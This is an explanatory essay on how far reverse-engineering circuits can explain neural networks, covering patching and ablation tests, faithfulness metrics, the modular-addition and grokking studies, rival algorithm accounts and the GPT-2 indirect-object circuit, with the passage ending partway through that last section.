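# How far can reverse-engineering circuits explain a neural network's behaviour?

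## What a circuit explanation claims and how it is tested

A neural network is a mathematical function with a very large number of adjustable constants, called weights. Engineers choose a training procedure, which adjusts the weights step by step until the network's outputs on a set of examples are close to the desired ones. Anyone with access to the trained network can print every weight, but reading them does not reveal how the network does its job. Mechanistic interpretability is the study of how a trained network computes its outputs. Researchers in this field often look for circuits, which are subsets of a network's parts and connections that they claim carry out a particular behaviour, such as adding two numbers or choosing the right form of a verb.

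Researchers disagree about how much of a network's behaviour they can explain by reverse-engineering its circuits. They disagree partly about the results, and partly because they use different standards for what counts as an explanation and score explanations differently.

### How a transformer turns text into a prediction

Most current language models, including those behind ChatGPT and Claude, are transformers. A transformer takes text split into tokens (words or fragments of words) and returns a score, called a logit, for every token in its vocabulary. A higher logit means a more probable next token. In the unfinished sentence "The athlete that the managers like", the next word should be "does" rather than "do", because the verb must agree with the singular "athlete", not the nearer plural "managers". *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026)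 includes this sentence in a set of grammar tests run on Llama 3.1 8B, an openly available model from Meta with about eight billion weights.

The model first replaces each token with a vector, which is a list of numbers. This vector is the starting value of the token's residual stream, a running vector that each of the model's layers reads from and adds to in turn.

The model's attention heads move information from earlier tokens to later ones. At a given position, a head computes a weight for each token so far, based on how well the position's "query" matches that token's "key". It then adds up transformed copies of those tokens' vectors in proportion to the weights. A head could thus bring information about "athlete" to the position of "like".

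The MLP block then processes each token's vector separately. It multiplies the vector by a matrix to get a longer list of numbers, applies a simple nonlinear function to each number (setting negative numbers to zero, for example), and multiplies by a second matrix to return to the original length. Each number in the longer list is the activation of one neuron. The activations change with every input, while the weights stay fixed.

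Neither the heads nor the MLP block overwrites the residual stream. They add to it:

vector after the layer = vector before the layer + output of the attention heads + output of the MLP block

After the last layer, the model multiplies the final token's vector by one more matrix to get the logits. The stream is a running sum, so the final vector can be written as the starting vector plus one contribution from each head and MLP block, as Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026) do in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a survey of the field. We can therefore ask what a single head contributed to "does". But what a late head adds depends on what earlier parts have already put into the stream, which complicates nearly every test of a circuit.

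### A list of parts and an algorithm

Researchers describe what happens inside this sum in terms of features and circuits. A feature is a property of the input that the network represents, such as "the subject is singular". The network may represent it in one neuron or as a direction in activation space, meaning a fixed pattern across many activations. Researchers dispute which of these is the better unit, since many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A circuit is part of a graph of the network's whole computation. The graph's nodes are heads, MLP blocks, neurons or features, and its edges are the routes by which the output of one node enters another. Barez and colleagues distinguish circuits for a task, found by averaging over a dataset of examples, from circuits for a single prompt.

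By this definition, a circuit could be just a list of important parts. *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022) also proposed an algorithm for how GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI model with 12 layers, completes "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The algorithm has three steps: find all the names so far, discard any that occurs twice, and output the one that is left. The paper assigned groups of attention heads to these steps. Besides locating the computation, this explanation describes what each group computes and in what order, and it has consequences that can be tested. For instance, if the sentence contains three different names and repeats none of them, the algorithm gives no reason to prefer any one name.

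*A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) distinguishes two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it yields the same outputs as the model. It is explanatorily faithful if its intermediate steps also match the model's activations, layer by layer. Two programs can sort a list into the same order by different methods, so checking only the sorted list does not show which method was used.

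The older vocabulary for this comes from the vision scientist David Marr, who in 1982 described three levels of understanding an information-processing machine. The computational level is what the machine computes and why. In the grammar example, the model computes the verb form that agrees with the subject, because that form is more likely to come next. The algorithmic level is the representations and steps the machine uses. The model might mark each noun as singular or plural, work out which noun is the subject, and carry that noun's number forward to the verb. Or it might use a cruder rule that works on most sentences. The implementation level is the physical realisation, which for a neural network means matrix multiplications on computer chips. Ayonrinde and Jaburi point out that researchers already know essentially everything about this last level. That is unusual for a science, since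 biologists, for example, start without such knowledge of the systems they study.

A circuit explanation describes a network at the algorithmic level, but it must also identify the parts of the network that implement the algorithm. Listing attention heads without explaining what they compute describes little more than the implementation. If nobody can locate a proposed algorithm in the network, it is only a hypothesis about how the task could be done, and the network may well do it differently.

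### One question asked in five ways

Researchers in other branches of interpretability ask different questions about the same model. Suppose we want to explain why Llama prefers "does" after "The athlete that the managers like".

A behavioural test would present many such sentences and count the correct answers. If the model does well even where a plural noun stands next to the verb, it cannot be copying the number of the nearest noun. This test is easy to run and needs no access to the model's internals, but many other rules would give the same answers. Barez and colleagues stress that two models with identical inputs and outputs can rely on very different computations, one sound and the other a brittle shortcut.

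Saliency methods identify which parts of the input mattered, typically by calculating how sensitive the score for "does" is to a small change in each input token. Here they would presumably pick out "athlete", but they would not show how the information got past "managers". They may also be unreliable. Barez and colleagues cite 2018 work by Adebayo and colleagues which found that some saliency methods are insensitive to the model's weights, and a method with that defect can hardly explain the model.

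In probing, the researcher records the activations at "like" for many sentences and trains a simple classifier on them to predict whether the subject is singular. If the classifier succeeds, the information is present at that point, but the model may not use it. Saphra and Wiegreffe (2024) note in *Mechanistic?* that, without careful experimental design, many early probes appeared to extract more from random vectors than from trained ones.

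Steering goes further because it changes the computation. One could take the average difference between activations on plural-subject and singular-subject sentences and add that direction to the residual stream while the model runs. If the model switches to "do", the direction causally influences the verb. But the model may not ordinarily use this direction, or may use others as well. Barez and colleagues likewise point out that a direction can make a model refuse more or less often without fully capturing how the model represents refusal.

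Researchers use circuit analysis to find which heads and neurons carried the subject's number to the end of the sentence, and how they turned it into a higher logit for "does". For this family of sentences, Arora and colleagues found that about 200 MLP neurons were enough to reproduce nearly all of the model's preference for the right verb form. The circuit included only MLP neurons, so the attention heads kept running throughout the test. The result therefore narrows down which neurons matter but doesn't show how the information travelled from "athlete" to the verb.

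These methods overlap. For example, a probe becomes a tool for mechanistic work once researchers intervene on the direction it has found and observe the effect on the output.

### What the word "mechanistic" covers

Chris Olah, then a researcher at OpenAI, coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" in 2020. According to Saphra and Wiegreffe, he wanted to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency methods, which dominated interpretability research on image classifiers but faced growing scepticism. In 2021 Elhage and colleagues at Anthropic defined the field by comparing it to reverse-engineering a compiled program into readable source code.

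The term has since spread beyond that meaning. Saphra and Wiegreffe find it used for research that identifies causal mechanisms, for any research that looks at a model's internals, for the work of a particular community with roots in AI safety, and for interpretability research on language models in general. They object that the label often reflects who wrote a paper more than the method it uses. Language researchers had been analysing neurons, attention and internal representations for years before the newer community arrived and, by Saphra and Wiegreffe's account, reinvented many of their methods. Some researchers want to reserve the term for work that traces a complete causal path from input to output. Most early circuit work would not meet that standard, because it describes only part of that path.

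Ayonrinde and Jaburi propose a definition by the type of explanation. A mechanistic explanation, for them, is:

- model-level: it concerns the network itself, and not a larger system that adds tools, elaborate sampling or further models;
- ontic: it refers to things that are really there in the network, and not to convenient fictions that help a person predict its behaviour;
- causal-mechanistic: it gives a continuous chain of steps from cause to effect, where other explanations offer a correlation, a purpose or a general law;
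- falsifiable: an experiment could show it to be wrong.

The four conditions are probably too strict as a description of the field. Ayonrinde and Jaburi regard ontic and causal explanation as necessary to what active researchers do, whereas Saphra and Wiegreffe observe that current work under the label rarely mentions causality. Both can be right if many researchers fall short of a standard they would accept. The conditions seem more useful as a checklist for a particular claim, though they leave two gaps. A model-level explanation may miss behaviour that arises only when several models interact, as Ayonrinde and Jaburi acknowledge. An account of how the finished network works can also meet all four conditions without explaining why training produced that mechanism.

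### Activation patching and ablation, step by step

Researchers test the causal part of a circuit claim by altering the network while it runs. The basic experiment is activation patching, which works as follows in the grammar example.

1. Choose two inputs that differ only in the property of interest: "The athlete that the managers like" and "The athletes that the managers like".
2. Choose a measure of the behaviour. A common one is the logit difference, here the score for "does" minus the score for "do".
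3. Run the model on both inputs and store the activations.
4. Run it on the singular sentence again, but at one chosen part (a head, say) replace the activation with the one stored from the plural sentence. Let everything after that point recompute as usual.
5. Subtract the new logit difference from the original one. The result is the causal effect of that part on that pair of inputs.

If the head carries the subject's number, the logit difference should drop, perhaps below zero. If the head does the same thing in both sentences, such as marking the start of a relative clause, the patch changes nothing. The experiment can therefore find only parts that respond to the contrast the researcher built into the pair. Researchers can also run the experiment in reverse, pasting an activation from the singular run into the plural one to see how much of the preference for "does" returns.

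Wang and colleagues refined the technique into path patching, which changes what one part of the network sends to another along a chosen route and leaves its other routes unchanged. Testing every connection this way takes a lot of computation. Automatic methods either remove connections one at a time, running the network again for each one, or use calculus to estimate all the effects at once. Arora and colleagues used the second approach to estimate a score for each neuron, then kept the highest-scoring ones. Researchers choose how many to keep, so a circuit's size depends partly on that choice.

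Ablation removes a part of the network by replacing its activation, so researchers must choose a replacement value. The obvious choice is zero, but Wang and colleagues found that this gave noisy results, possibly because later parts of the network depend on the usual average value of earlier ones. They instead used the average activation over similar sentences, which removes information that varies between the sentences (which name it is) but keeps what they share (that a name comes next). A third option is to use the activation from another input, as in patching.

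*Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) shows that small changes in the ablation method can considerably shift the scores for the same circuit. The paper argues that this happens because the method partly defines the task. In the sentence about Mary and John, zero ablation also destroys the information that a name should come next, so a good circuit has to include the components that determine this. Average ablation preserves that information, so a good circuit only has to pick the right name. A circuit found with one method may therefore score poorly under the other, even though neither method is wrong.

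### Four criteria and a worked example

To score a circuit, researchers ablate everything outside it and measure what the circuit can do alone. They compare the result with the full network and with a network in which they have ablated every node. Arora and colleagues, following Marks, Rager and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Feature Circuits*, use this formula:

faithfulness = (circuit score − fully ablated score) / (full score − fully ablated score)

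A value of 1, or 100%, means the circuit alone performs as well as the whole network. The invented example below uses an average logit difference as the score.

| What is left running | Score |
|---|---|
| The full network | 4.0 |
| Nothing (every node ablated) | 0.5 |
| The circuit alone | 3.3 |
| Everything except the circuit | 1.9 |

Faithfulness is (3.3 − 0.5) / (4.0 − 0.5) = 2.8 / 3.5, or 80%. The last row of the table gives the value with the circuit ablated, 1.9. Putting this through the same formula gives 1.4 / 3.5, so 40% of the behaviour survives without the circuit. An ablated circuit carries no information about the particular sentence, so this 40% must have reached the output by another route. A faithfulness of 80% therefore does not mean that the circuit accounts for 80% of the behaviour and the rest of the network for the other 20%.

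Necessity is how much of the behaviour is lost when the circuit is removed:

necessity = (full score − score without the circuit) / (full score − fully ablated score)

In the example this is 2.1 / 3.5, or 60%, so removing the circuit leaves 40% of the score. If the parts of a network simply added up, removing a circuit with a faithfulness of 80% would leave only 20%. The extra 20 points mean that the parts interact. The network may do the same job twice in parallel, or some parts may contribute only when the usual ones are missing. Wang and colleagues found heads of this second kind in GPT-2. The figures also depend on whether one subtracts the fully ablated score. Barez and colleagues do not subtract it, which for the same table would give 82.5% for the circuit alone and a necessity of 52.5%.

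A circuit is complete if it contains everything the network uses for the behaviour, including backup routes. *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models* (2024) describes a test by Wang and colleagues, which ablates the same randomly chosen parts in the circuit and the full network and checks whether the two still behave alike. Suppose knocking out one head lowers the full network's score from 4.0 to 3.7 but the circuit's from 3.3 to 1.2. The network evidently has a substitute for that head that the circuit lacks. In principle, the test should be repeated for every possible group of parts, but there are far too many, and *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) reports the concern that a small sample may be unreliable. It adopts the simpler test of removing the entire circuit and seeing what remains.

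This simpler test is the necessity test under another name, which makes the terminology confusing. Arora and colleagues use "completeness" for the surviving share, which is 40% in the example and ideally zero. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* (2026) lists necessity and completeness as a single criterion. It is better to keep them apart, because removing the whole circuit is only one of the many ablations that a complete circuit should withstand. A good result on that test is evidence of completeness but does not establish it.

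Minimality requires every part of the circuit to be needed. Without this requirement, the other criteria would be trivial to meet, since the entire network is a perfectly faithful and complete circuit for anything it does. Researchers usually test minimality by ablating parts of the circuit and checking whether performance changes. If two parts do the same job, each can look unnecessary until both are removed. Minimality also trades off against faithfulness, because smaller circuits tend to reproduce less of the behaviour.

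Each of these numbers can mislead when read alone. *Slaying the Hydra* (2026) reports a removal score alongside faithfulness because, as the example illustrates, a circuit may be able to do the task even though the intact network hardly depends on it. An average can also hide differences between sentences. The circuit in the table would still score 3.3 if it reached 6.1 on half of the sentences and 0.5, the same as with no circuit at all, on the other half.

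A more troubling result is that choosing the more faithful of two circuits can mean rejecting the better one. *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?* (2026) reports running each automatic search method 30 times per task, with 100 prompts each time, and comparing circuits of equal size from the same method by how they behaved on fresh inputs. In some cases the more faithful circuit did worse. Comparison with chance does not help much here. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, all 75 circuits outperformed 100 random sets of connections of the same size, but this is a low bar because a random fragment of a network usually does nothing useful.

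One response is to test circuits in more ways. *CircuitKIT* (2026), a software toolkit, scores a circuit on six measures. These include whether a search on a different sample of examples finds the same circuit, and whether the circuit's score holds up on prompts that are paraphrased or contain added distractions.

### Four questions for a circuit claim

For anyone trying to judge a published circuit, these tests come down to four questions.

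The sentence pairs, the measure and the type of ablation all help determine which behaviour was explained and on which inputs. The explained behaviour is usually narrower than the one named in the paper's title. For example, "subject–verb agreement" in the work of Arora and colleagues covers four sentence patterns.

**How much of the behaviour does the explanation reproduce?** Answering this requires at least measuring the circuit's faithfulness and how much of the behaviour remains when the circuit is removed, and stating the ablation method used.

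One test of a circuit explanation is whether it holds on inputs that were not used to find it. Arora and colleagues searched for circuits using 300 sentence pairs per pattern and tested them on 40 others. This guards against a circuit that fits accidents of the sample. But the 40 pairs followed the same patterns as the 300, so the test provides little evidence about agreement in ordinary prose.

Faithfulness, necessity, completeness and minimality are measured on a finished network, so they cannot show why training produced the behaviour. That requires other evidence, such as a record of the network at successive stages of training, or a second network trained on different data.

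## Modular addition: a small network explained almost completely

Addition modulo 113 starts again from 0 on reaching 113, as a clock starts again after 12, so 100 + 20 gives 7. Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, trained a small transformer on this task and worked out how it computes its answers. The task suits this kind of work because researchers can test an explanation on all 113 × 113 = 12,769 possible questions, which nobody can do for English sentences.

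The transformer has one layer, with four attention heads and an MLP block of 512 neurons. It receives three tokens, a, b and "=", and its answer is the number with the highest logit at "=". Nanda and colleagues trained it on 30% of the questions and tested it on the rest.

### Numbers as positions on a circle

The algorithm has three steps.

1. The network places each number on a circle. It represents a by two coordinates, cos(2πka/p) and sin(2πka/p), where p is the modulus (here 113) and k is a whole number called the frequency. With k = 1 the numbers from 0 to 112 go round the circle once, and with k = 14 they go round 14 times. The network uses several such circles at once.
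2. It combines the coordinates of a and b into the coordinates of a + b, using two identities from school trigonometry. With w = 2πk/p, these are:

   cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

   sin(w(a + b)) = sin(wa)cos(wb) + cos(wa)sin(wb)
3. For every possible answer c, it uses a similar identity to compute cos(w(a + b − c)), and adds up the results for all its frequencies:

   logit for c = sum over k of cos(2πk(a + b − c)/p)

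In the trained network, each cosine also has its own constant multiplier. A cosine is at most 1, and it equals 1 for the right answer because a + b − c is then a multiple of p, which makes the angle a whole number of turns.

Take 7 + 5 modulo 10, with the frequencies k = 1 and k = 3. The right answer is 2.

| Candidate c | k = 1 | k = 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1.00 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 3 | 0.81 | −0.31 | 0.50 |
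| 4 | 0.31 | −0.81 | −0.50 |
| 5 | −0.31 | 0.81 | 0.50 |
| 6 | −0.81 | 0.31 | −0.50 |
| 7 | −1.00 | −1.00 | −2.00 |

The remaining candidates 1, 0, 9 and 8 score the same as 3, 4, 5 and 6 respectively. With k = 1 alone, the right answer would beat its neighbours by only 0.19. Adding the second frequency, which is low at those neighbours, where the first is high, increases the lead to 1.50.

The problem is worse with 113 candidates. At frequency 14, a wrong answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998, almost the same as the right one, but frequency 35 rules it out with a score of −0.990. An answer that is off by 16 scores high at both frequencies (0.994 and 0.961), but only −0.56 at frequency 52. A single frequency would still rank the right answer first, but the network would have to magnify a tiny lead enormously to be confident, and the training procedure penalised large weights.

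The second step needs products such as cos(wa)cos(wb). Much of a transformer only adds, but an attention head multiplies a token's vector by an attention weight. In two of the four heads, the weight on a is roughly one half plus a wave that depends on a and b. This weight multiplies vectors that contain waves of the same frequency, so the output contains the required products. The other two heads mainly amplify the coordinates.

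### The evidence from one network

Nanda and colleagues first found the frequencies by applying a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence of numbers into waves, to the network's weights. The matrix that turns numbers into vectors could have used any of 56 frequencies. It had substantial weight on six, and later parts of the network used five of them: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. The matrix from the neurons to the logits consisted almost entirely of ten directions, a cosine and a sine for each of the five frequencies. The remainder was less than 0.55% of the matrix's size.

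The neurons' combined activity along each of the ten directions also followed the predicted cosine or sine of w(a + b), which explained between 93% and 98% of its variance. Of the 512 neurons, 433 responded mainly to one frequency. The formula for the logits explained 95% of their variance across all questions and candidate answers.

The measure for the ablations was the loss, the quantity that training reduces. It is close to zero when the network assigns nearly all the probability to the right answer, and about 4.7 when it spreads the probability evenly over the 113 possible answers.

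| Change to the network | Loss |
|---|---|
| None | 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Replace 433 neurons with fitted formulas in sines and cosines | 2.5 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the ten directions between neurons and logits | 1.2 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Keep only the five frequencies in the logits | 0.7 × 10⁻⁷ |
| Remove the ten directions | 5.27 |

This is very strong evidence by the standards of the field. Removing what the explanation names makes the network perform worse than guessing, while removing nearly everything else makes it perform slightly better. That improvement means the formula doesn't match the network exactly, because the network also contains some activity that the formula omits and that slightly reduces its performance.

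The account is weakest on the MLP block. *Modular addition without black-boxes* (2024) objects that Nanda and colleagues showed what the neurons' output looks like without explaining how the neurons produce it. It also argues that listing the block's output for every input would not explain it, because the list would be as long as the thing it describes. It proposes that the neurons together perform numerical integration, approximating the area under a curve by adding up many small pieces.

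Nanda and colleagues repeated the analysis on four more networks that differed only in their random starting weights. All four used the same algorithm with three or four frequencies each, though the frequencies differed between networks. Networks trained with other moduli, more data or a second layer also used variants of this algorithm, though the formula sometimes fit them less closely. For one network with only two frequencies, the formula explained 64% of the variance in the logits.

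### Why the right answers came late

The network got all its training questions right early on by memorising the answers. Its accuracy on the other questions stayed low until about 10,000 epochs (passes through the training questions), when it rose quite suddenly to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported this delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

Knowing the final algorithm, Nanda and colleagues could look for it in earlier versions of the network. They used two measures:

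- **Restricted loss** is the loss when only the five final frequencies remain in the logits. It falls once the general algorithm begins to work, even if memorised answers still drown it out.
- **Excluded loss** is the loss on the training questions when those five frequencies are removed. A network that answers from memory hardly needs them, since memorised answers are spread over all frequencies. The loss rises as the network comes to depend on the general algorithm.

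Up to about epoch 1,400 the network only memorised. From then until about epoch 9,400, the general circuit was forming. Excluded loss rose and restricted loss began to fall, while the ordinary training and test losses stayed flat. Between epochs 9,400 and 14,000 the memorised component shrank and test accuracy jumped. The sudden part of grokking was therefore the removal of the memorised solution, after the general circuit had formed gradually over thousands of epochs.

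The likely cause is weight decay, the penalty on large weights. The total size of the weights fell while the circuit formed, and fell sharply during the final clean-up. Without weight decay or some substitute, the networks never generalised. With at least 60% of the questions in the training set, they generalised without delay. Nanda and colleagues suggest that memorising more questions requires a larger total weight, whereas the general algorithm requires the same total for any number of questions, so with enough data the general algorithm requires less from the start.

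*On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026) follows two-layer networks from the start of training to the final algorithm, and also divides grokking into three stages. In its account, weight decay prunes frequencies the network doesn't need and turns a disturbed version of the wave pattern into a clean one. The paper agrees with Nanda and colleagues about the role of weight decay, but treats the early and late solutions as more similar than they do.

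This goes further than most circuit research towards explaining why training produced a mechanism, but the explanation still comes after the fact. Both measures require the frequencies of the finished network, and Nanda and colleagues say they cannot predict when the jump will come.

### The clock and the pizza

*The Clock and the Pizza* (Zhong, Liu and colleagues, 2023) showed that a modest change to the network can lead to a different algorithm. Zhong and colleagues trained transformers to add modulo 59, one with ordinary attention and one with constant attention, which always gives a and b equal weight. The network with ordinary attention used the algorithm described above, which they call the clock because it adds angles. Constant attention cannot multiply a's coordinates by b's, and the network that had it used a different algorithm, which they call the pizza.

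The pizza algorithm averages the two points on the circle, which gives the point midway between them, somewhere inside the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on the same line through the centre. The network can therefore find the answer by working out which slice of the disc the midpoint lies in. In coordinates, with w as before:

midpoint = cos(w(a − b)/2) × (cos(w(a + b)/2), sin(w(a + b)/2))

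The bracket contains half the angle that the network needs. The factor in front can be negative, which moves the midpoint to the opposite side of the centre. Absolute values solve both problems. They remove the sign, and |cos t| − |sin t| is close to cos 2t, which doubles the angle. Neurons that set negative numbers to zero can easily compute absolute values in pairs, one for x and one for −x. The resulting logit is the clock's, with an extra factor:

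pizza logit for c = |cos(w(a − b)/2)| × cos(w(a + b − c))

The extra factor makes the pizza testable, because it predicts errors when a and b lie on opposite sides of the circle. On a clock face, the midpoint of 1 and 7 is the centre, and so is the midpoint of 2 and 8, although the sums differ. The constant-attention network behaved as predicted. When Zhong and colleagues removed all but one of its circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in its logits and the clock formula about 75%. Its accuracy was 33% with one circle and 91% with three, since pairs that are opposite on one circle need not be opposite on another. The network with ordinary attention needed only three circles to reach 100%.

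They then varied the strength of attention between these extremes. Most networks with circular representations used the pizza algorithm below a certain strength and the clock above it. This threshold was higher for wider networks. Only 34% of the one-layer transformers that learned the task perfectly passed a strict test of circularity, and the share was between 6% and 12% for those with two to four layers. The others arranged the numbers along lines or more complicated curves, which Zhong and colleagues left for later study. A nearly complete explanation of one network therefore does not reliably show how other networks do the same task.

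*Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that clocks and pizzas are two versions of one more abstract algorithm, an approximate form of the Chinese remainder theorem. That theorem lets one identify a number from its remainders. For example, 11 is the only number below 15 that leaves 2 when divided by 3 and 1 when divided by 5. In a pizza network with modulus 59, the neurons of frequency 15 respond to numbers about 3.93 (59/15) apart, so a neuron that is active at *a* is also active near *a* + 4 and *a* − 4. These neurons give a rough remainder on division by 3.93. Groups of neurons with other frequencies give other rough remainders, and only the right answer fits them all. The paper finds the same pattern in a clock network.

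This seems right, but the difference remains. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) restates it as a difference in what the attention layer outputs, which is a sum of angles in the clock, requiring multiplication, and a plain sum of vectors in the pizza. Whether these count as one algorithm or two depends on how detailed an explanation one wants.

### From addition to multiplication and permutations

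Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but their weights looked much less orderly. They seemed to use all the frequencies, while networks trained on addition used only a few. *Towards Empirical Interpretation of Internal Circuits and Properties in Grokked Transformers* (2024) found that a measure of how few frequencies dominate tracks grokking well for addition, but that multiplication needs a different measure. These results suggested that networks use a messier algorithm for multiplication.

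*The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes the apparent mess to the way the network was analysed. Replacing numbers with their logarithms turns multiplication into addition, even in modular arithmetic. Modulo 7, the successive powers of 3 are 1, 3, 2, 6, 4, 5, so 2 is 3² and 6 is 3³. Multiplying 2 by 6 means adding the exponents to get 3⁵, which is 5, the same as 12 modulo 7. When the paper applied the Fourier transform to the numbers in this order, a few frequencies stood out again and the neurons fell into clear groups. Earlier analyses had used the usual order 1, 2, 3, in which these wave patterns don't appear. When researchers fail to find a simple algorithm, the reason may therefore be their choice of coordinates.

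Combining permutations, or ways of rearranging a list, is a harder case. Five items have 120 permutations, and the network must output the one that results from applying two in succession. Two teams studied the same kind of one-hidden-layer network on this task and disagreed about how it works.

In *A Toy Model of Universality*, Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) proposed that the network represents each permutation as a matrix, multiplies the two matrices, and compares the product with the matrix for each possible answer. The Fourier algorithm is a special case, since a rotation of the circle can be written as a 2 × 2 matrix. Their evidence is similar to that for addition. The two sets of matrices that the network seemed to use explained 85% of the variance in its logits, and removing the product of the main set from the neurons raised the loss from almost nothing to 7.55. Networks trained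 from different random starting weights relied on different sets of matrices. Chughtai and colleagues conclude that the general algorithm is universal, but that the circuits in any one network are partly arbitrary.

Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023), in *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, repeated the experiment and found no matrix multiplication. They found that almost every neuron receives only a few distinct values from each permutation. For example, a neuron may test whether the combined permutation puts item 5 in first place. This happens when one permutation moves the item to some intermediate place and the other moves it from there to first place. Each permutation contributes 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4, depending on the intermediate place, and the two contributions cancel if and only if the places match. Neurons of this kind for all 25 combinations of item and place are enough to identify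 the answer.

The two accounts are closer than they sound. Any quantity that depends only on where one item goes can also be written, apart from a constant, using the entries of the main set of matrices that Chughtai and colleagues found. Much of their evidence would therefore look the same if Stander and colleagues were right. The remaining dispute is over how the neurons get from the two inputs to the answer. It is worrying that two careful teams could disagree about this in a network with a single hidden layer. Stander and colleagues say it took extensive effort to understand why the two accounts differed.

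### When several explanations fit perfectly

The clock and the pizza belong to different networks, and Zhong and colleagues had tests that could tell them apart. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) asked whether a single network can have several explanations that all pass the usual tests. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is true. The network was small enough for them to list every possible circuit.

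They found 85 different circuits that reproduced the network's answers without error. When they looked for ways to read the neurons in these circuits as logic gates, they found 25 interpretations that matched the activations exactly. They also worked in the opposite direction, starting from two algorithms for the task:

- "at least one input is true, and they are not both true"
- "the first is true and the second is not, or the second is true and the first is not"

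For each algorithm, the researchers searched the network for groups of neurons that could represent its intermediate steps. A match counted only if changing the neurons affected the network's output in the same way that changing the corresponding step affected the algorithm's output. Both algorithms had perfect matches, 159 in total.

A network with six hidden neurons and four basic input combinations may be a special case, because it leaves few ways for an explanation to fail. The tests on the modular addition network were more demanding in this respect, because the formula had to predict more than a million logits. But language models have far more parts in which researchers could find a match for an explanation, and researchers can test only a sample of the inputs, so there is no obvious reason to expect the problem to shrink with size.

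Méloux and colleagues leave open how much this matters. Someone who only wants to predict or control a network can use any explanation that works. To know which algorithm the network runs, researchers need either stricter criteria or several independent kinds of evidence, because the usual tests are too weak.

### From an explanation to a guaranteed accuracy

Ablation tests give averages over the inputs tested. In *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024) set a stricter test, which is to use the explanation to prove a lower bound on the network's accuracy. The trivial proof runs the network on every possible input. It gives the exact accuracy and requires no understanding, but it quickly becomes impractical as inputs get longer. A good explanation should allow a much shorter proof, because it shows which cases can be treated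 together. The proof has to assume the worst about anything the explanation doesn't cover. *Evaluating Explanations* (2025) therefore treats compact proofs as a way to score an explanation on both accuracy and simplicity.

Gross and colleagues studied an easier task than modular addition, which was to output the largest of four numbers between 0 and 63. Their transformers had one attention head and no MLP block. The head attends more to larger numbers, about 3.4 times more for each step up, and copies what it attends to. The team trained 151 such networks and tried 102 proof strategies on each.

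| Proof | Average guaranteed accuracy | Approximate number of operations |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 16.8 million inputs | 99.92% | 141 trillion |
| Split the network into its three routes from input to output | 95.3% | 34 million |
| Also use the explanation of how attention depends on size | 70.2% | 2 million |

The second proof works because, in these networks, correct answers on certain simple inputs, with at most three distinct numbers, guarantee correct answers on the rest. It needs about four million times less computation than the first, and the accuracy it guarantees is less than five percentage points lower. The third uses nearly everything that Gross and colleagues understood about the network, yet guarantees only 70% accuracy. Without a technique that takes advantage of some parts hardly varying, that figure falls to 35%.

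The networks are right 99.92% of the time, so the lower bounds reflect gaps in the explanation. Gross and colleagues found that the bound was generally tighter in networks where attention came closer to the simple description. The main obstacle was the accumulation of small errors. An explanation replaces each matrix with a simpler one and ignores a small remainder. In the real network these remainders are mostly harmless when combined, but nobody has a short explanation of why, so a proof must allow for the worst combination. For three successive matrices, the worst case was orders of magnitude larger than the actual error, which made the guarantee worthless. Since the remainders multiply with every layer, this is a serious problem for proving things about large models in this way.

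Proofs may be more useful for comparing rival explanations of small networks. In *Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks*, Wu, Jaburi and colleagues (2024) took this approach to networks like those that Chughtai and Stander had disagreed about. They proposed a new description of the circuit, intended to unify the earlier accounts, and ran compact proofs based on it. A good bound shows that an explanation captures enough of the network to guarantee its performance. But a rival explanation might support an equally good bound, so the problem that Méloux and colleagues raised remains.

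## Completing a sentence with the right name: a circuit in GPT-2 and its later tests

Unlike a network that only adds, GPT-2 small learned to predict the next word of ordinary text, so it has many behaviours and researchers must choose one to explain. Wang and colleagues chose indirect object identification. For example, after "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the next word should be "Mary", the indirect object, and not "John", the subject.

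The test sentences came from 15 templates filled in with names, places and objects. Across 100,000 of them, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one 99.3% of the time. The right name's logit was higher by 3.56 on average.

### Twenty-six heads in seven groups

GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads, 12 in each of its 12 layers. Wang and colleagues used path patching to work backwards from the output, looking first for heads that directly affect the logit difference, then for heads that feed into those, and so on. The activations they patched in came from versions of the same sentences with three unrelated names, which kept the grammar without repeating a name. They identified 26 heads in seven groups.

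| Group | Heads | What they do in the example |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicate token heads | 3 | At the second "John", attend to the first "John" |
| Previous token heads | 2 | At "went", record that the word before was "John" |
| Induction heads | 4 | At the second "John", use that record to attend to "went" |
| S-inhibition heads | 4 | At the final "to", attend to the second "John" and turn the name movers away from "John" |
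| Name mover heads | 3 | At the final "to", attend to "Mary" and raise its score |
| Negative name mover heads | 2 | Attend to names in the same way, but lower their scores |
| Backup name mover heads | 8 | Mostly take over when the name movers are missing |

The network thus detects the repetition by two routes, one direct and one through the word after the first "John". Three of the heads on these routes have blurry attention patterns, and Wang and colleagues label them "fuzzy". Induction heads usually help predict that a sequence will continue as it did before. Here they help locate the first "John", but Wang and colleagues did not work out how.

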